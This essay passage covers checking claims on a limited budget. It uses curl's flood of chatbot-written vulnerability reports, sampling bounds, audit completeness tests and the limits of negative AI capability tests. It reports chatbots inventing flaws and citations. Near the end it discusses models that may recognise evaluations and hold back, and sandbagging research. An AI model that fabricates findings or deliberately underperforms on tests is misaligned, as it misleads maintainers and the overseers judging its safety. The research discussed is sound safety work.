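Something similar happened to the maintainers of curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Strangers send them reports of security flaws, each a claim that a particular flaw exists. The project used to pay for reports of real flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. According to LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one report in six had once described a real flaw, but that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30 as people sent in text written by chatbots.

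*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example in which the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that three or four members of the security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, which is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl. If all reports took equally long, the team would spend 9 to 72 person-hours per real flaw when one report in six is real, and about 38 to 300 when one in 25 is.

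Some reports take longer to assess than others. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that the team quickly dismissed most of them, though assessment could take from hours to several days. A maintainer can expose a made-up function by searching the source code, which contains all of curl's functions. The ratio of 30 to 1 may therefore be far too high for the crudest fabrications, which did harm mainly because there were so many of them.

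The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports were no longer a problem, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Ending the rewards removed one reason to invent reports, but it can't be the whole explanation. The AI tools had probably improved too, since nearly all reports still involved AI and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate without payment.

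Higher-quality reports take the maintainers more time, with hours to days of work per issue, according to Stenberg's October slides. When a plausible report describes a real oddity in the code, somebody has to decide whether it endangers users. In July 2026 the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month, which *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog they feared did not appear, and Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026 counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity. But by his email of 24 October 2026, about ten were arriving each day.

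curl's latest policy took effect on 26 October. Reporters must now post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report. He hopes that outsiders will share it by helping to assess reports and write fixes. In exchange, attackers get slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws. The project has also asked reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-written text, which moves some of the reading back to the person who sent it.

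The maintainers considered charging a fee that they would refund for proper reports. A fee would make it expensive to flood them with reports, but Stenberg rejected the idea because it would also keep out some people who had found real flaws, and because international payments are a burden to manage.

A batch of reports in November shows how the problem has changed. Anthropic scans important open-source projects with its AI models, and it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted them:

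| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing. The team was no longer searching for things that didn't exist, but it was overloaded with true claims that mattered little. The budget model assumes a true claim takes a minute and doesn't account for large numbers of them. Anthropic sent another 25 findings in the first week of December, and Stenberg put off all work on them until after the next release in an email on 5 December 2026.

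### What a clean sample proves

An editor who can't afford to check every citation can check a random sample. Let r be the share of citations that are fabricated, and suppose the editor checks n of them, chosen independently, and recognises every fabrication. The chance of finding none is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

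Under the rule of three, if n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean checks and about 1% after 300. The exact formula gives 299 clean checks to exclude a rate of 1% at the same confidence level.

If the editor catches each fabrication only 70% of the time, a check exposes one with probability 0.7r, and the editor needs 427 clean checks to exclude a 1% rate. This correction requires knowing the editor's catch rate. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a catch rate measured in a test with many fabrications would be too high. If someone knows which fabrications the editor overlooks and produces only those, the catch rate is zero and no number of checks is enough.

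The bound means that if the rate were 1% or more, a sample this large would be clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the editor believed beforehand.

Only a full check can bring the upper bound on the fabrication rate down to zero, because a sample gives almost the same results when the rate is very low as when it is zero. If one citation in 10,000 is fabricated, 300 random checks will find no fabrications 97% of the time, so a clean sample does little to distinguish that rate from zero.

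Finding a problem takes much less work than clearing a batch. With 5% fabricated, the editor checks an average of 19 real citations before reaching the first fabricated one, which takes 49 minutes in total at the assumed checking times. A clean sample of 299 takes 299 minutes. An editor who returns a batch at the first fabrication will therefore deal with bad batches quickly and spend most of the time on good ones. This rule also fails many acceptable batches. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the rate the editor will tolerate, a sample of 299 will contain at least one fabrication 78% of the time.

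The checks must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 citations come from 20 reports with 50 citations each, and a chatbot invented all 50 in one report. The overall rate is still 5%. If the editor picks six reports at random and checks all 300 of their citations, there is a 70% chance of missing the bad report. Checking 300 citations drawn at random from the whole batch would almost certainly include some of the invented ones.

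### Two directions of an audit

All of these samples start from existing citations, so they can't reveal a source that the author should have cited but didn't. Financial auditors ask separately whether what was recorded is real and whether anything is missing. AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence for companies listed in the United States, calls the first question existence or occurrence, which includes whether "recorded transactions have occurred during a given period". It calls the second completeness, which means that everything that "should be presented in the financial statements" is there.

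To test existence, the auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the evidence behind them, such as an invoice, a delivery note or the machine itself. The test for completeness runs in the opposite direction. The auditor starts with evidence from outside the ledger and checks whether the ledger has a matching entry.

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. It received £40,000 of steel on 20 December, didn't record the debt, and paid the supplier in January. An auditor could check every debt in the December ledger against its invoice and find every one correct. The missing debt isn't in the ledger, so a sample of any size has no chance of including it. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, states that when the worry is that a company has understated what it owes suppliers, testing the recorded amounts "would not be relevant".

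Auditors therefore carry out a search for unrecorded liabilities:

1. They list payments that the company made in the weeks after the year-end, along with invoices it hasn't paid yet.
2. For each large one, they find out when the goods or services arrived.
3. If that was before the year-end, they look for the debt in the December ledger.
4. They also compare suppliers' own statements with the ledger, and look for delivery records that don't match any invoice.

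The January payment for the steel leads the auditors to the missing debt. They don't have to search every document in the company, because a real debt usually leaves a trace when somebody pays it or asks for payment. They can still miss a debt that has left no trace by the time of the audit, such as a secret promise to a customer. A company that wants to look healthy is more likely to invent assets and hide debts, so auditors concentrate on checking that the recorded assets exist and that no debts are missing.

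A report written by an AI system can include false findings or omit real ones. Suppose a model reads 2,000 customer complaints and lists 40 that describe a safety incident, with a reference to each. A checker can catch any invented incident by looking up those 40 complaints, but has to read complaints that aren't on the list to find omissions. If the checker reads 300 of the other 1,960, chosen at random, and finds no incidents, the model may still have missed as many as 17, more than 40% of the number it reported. To rule out four or more omissions with 95% confidence, the checker would have to read about 1,030 of the unlisted complaints.

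A checker can save work by using the auditors' method, starting from traces that a missed incident may have left elsewhere, such as refunds, repair records or letters from lawyers, and looking for each one in the model's list. Giving the job to another model without a list of these traces is risky, because the AI judges of clinical notes caught additions far more often than omissions.

When curl's maintainers reviewed the 45 scanner findings, they were checking claims of existence. Their verdicts show how often the scanner raised a false alarm, but not what it missed. To learn that, they would need flaws found by other means. Anthropic's Mythos model found only one problem, of low severity, when it first scanned curl, according to Stenberg's spring 2026 post *The pressure*. Stenberg's email of 16 October 2026 reports that the project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release that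 month. In an email of 14 November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had since found one of high severity. The code and the tools changed between the first scan and these later findings, so we can't tell how many of the flaws the scan missed. But anyone who took its result as evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws would have been badly wrong.

Two independent searches make it possible to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one scanner finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first scanner found 10 of the second one's 15, so its detection probability is about 67%, and there are probably about 20/0.67, or 30, flaws in total. Together the scanners found 25, which leaves about 5. This estimate is too low if the scanners tend to find the same flaws. That is a danger with AI tools, as curl's maintainers often receive duplicate reports from people who ran the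 same tool.

### What a negative safety test shows

Developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. If a tester gets a model to do something dangerous even once, and confirms that the result is genuine, the model has that capability. If every attempt fails, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks the capability depends on how likely the tests were to reveal it.

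Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2.

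The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence. Teams of experts used the model in two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. However, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

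The teams also ran into serious problems with the software around the model, which were not necessarily caused by the model. Such problems weaken a negative result, because a team that loses hours to a faulty tool has less chance of showing what the model can do, and an attacker might have better tools.

The sample is also small. Even if all 32 participants had worked alone and none had produced a workable plan, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 9%. Because they worked in teams, there were fewer independent attempts and the bound is higher. The bound also applies only to people with similar skills working under similar conditions.

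Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. He argues mostly from priors. The results were modestly better than those of earlier models, and a modest improvement is unlikely to have been enough to cross it. But he expects a sudden jump at some point and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". In the failed-search formula, this means he accepts a low p for this model but doubts that d is high.

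Both halves of that seem right, but the first gets weaker each time it is applied to a new model. If, for illustration, each new model has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold and the tests can't detect it, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the next ten will cross it unnoticed. Mowshowitz also asks Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell which finding would refute the claim that the capability is absent, so they can't judge how hard the testers looked for one.

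Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The discussion of misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. If a model recognises a test and holds back, testers can look in the right place and still find nothing, as happened to the searchers listening for Flight 447's silent beacons.

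One way to measure d is to plant what the testers are looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues trained some models to underperform deliberately and asked a second team to pick them out, which the team couldn't do reliably. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

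To exclude a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, a developer needs about 3 million clean tests. If the model then has 100 million conversations, the behaviour could still appear about 100 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues proposed a way to predict such behaviour from fewer tests. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce the harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did, because that probability can be far too small to show up in a few attempts. The highest probability in a set of prompts rises in a regular way as the set grows. They fitted that pattern to a small set and used it to predict the highest probability in sets up to a thousand times larger.

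In their 2025 conference paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a related problem in very small models. They found that searching for inputs that trigger the rare output, then correcting for the search, worked better than sampling inputs at random. Like Jones and colleagues' method, theirs gets more information from each test than whether it passed or failed. But Jones and colleagues' forecast holds only if real users send the same kinds of prompt as the testers, and Wu and Hilton's estimate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so neither covers an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

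### Where the next hour should go

In the cost model, the best use of the first hours is to run every item through the quickest test that can confirm the claim. For citations, that test is the identifier lookup, and for a software flaw, it is running the code that is supposed to trigger the flaw. The lookup clears 900 of the 1,000 citations in about a fifth of the time a full check takes.

For each remaining claim, let q be the chance that another t minutes of searching will settle it, and V the value of settling it, measured in minutes of the checker's time. The checker should take the claim with the highest qV/t first, and stop when qV is less than t for every claim. Suppose the editor has spent ten minutes on each of the 60 citations that are still unfound. For another 20 minutes on one of them, q is 1/6, so going on is worthwhile only if rescuing a real citation is worth more than two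 hours. A claim that could overturn a whole conclusion has a high V and is worth a long search even if q is small.

Returning unsupported claims to their authors saves time but is too risky when rejecting a true claim would do great harm. curl's maintainers could refuse reports for a month because few recent flaws had been serious, but a hospital could not do the same with reports of drug reactions.

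Sampling suits a checker who needs to know roughly how common errors are, but not one for whom a single error would be disastrous. Either way, some of the budget should go to testing for omissions and some to planting known errors to measure d, because every bound depends on it. How much to spend on checking listed entries and how much on looking for missing ones depends on which error is more likely and which does more damage. For a list of a drug's side effects, a missing entry is probably worse than a doubtful one.

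Much of this advice depends on real items being quick to confirm. If confirming a real item took 10 minutes and rejecting a fabricated one took 1, the 1,000 citations would need 9,550 minutes, and the real ones would take more than 99% of them. Limits meant to cut short the search for fabrications would then mostly throw out real items. The situation at curl in late 2026 looks more like this, and the useful decision there is which true reports are important enough to handle first.

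Fabricators can also adapt. If editors start rejecting citations without a working identifier, a careless author's chatbot can cite real papers that don't support the text. All 1,000 identifiers would then lead to real works, and the editor would spend 500 minutes checking them and approve every citation.
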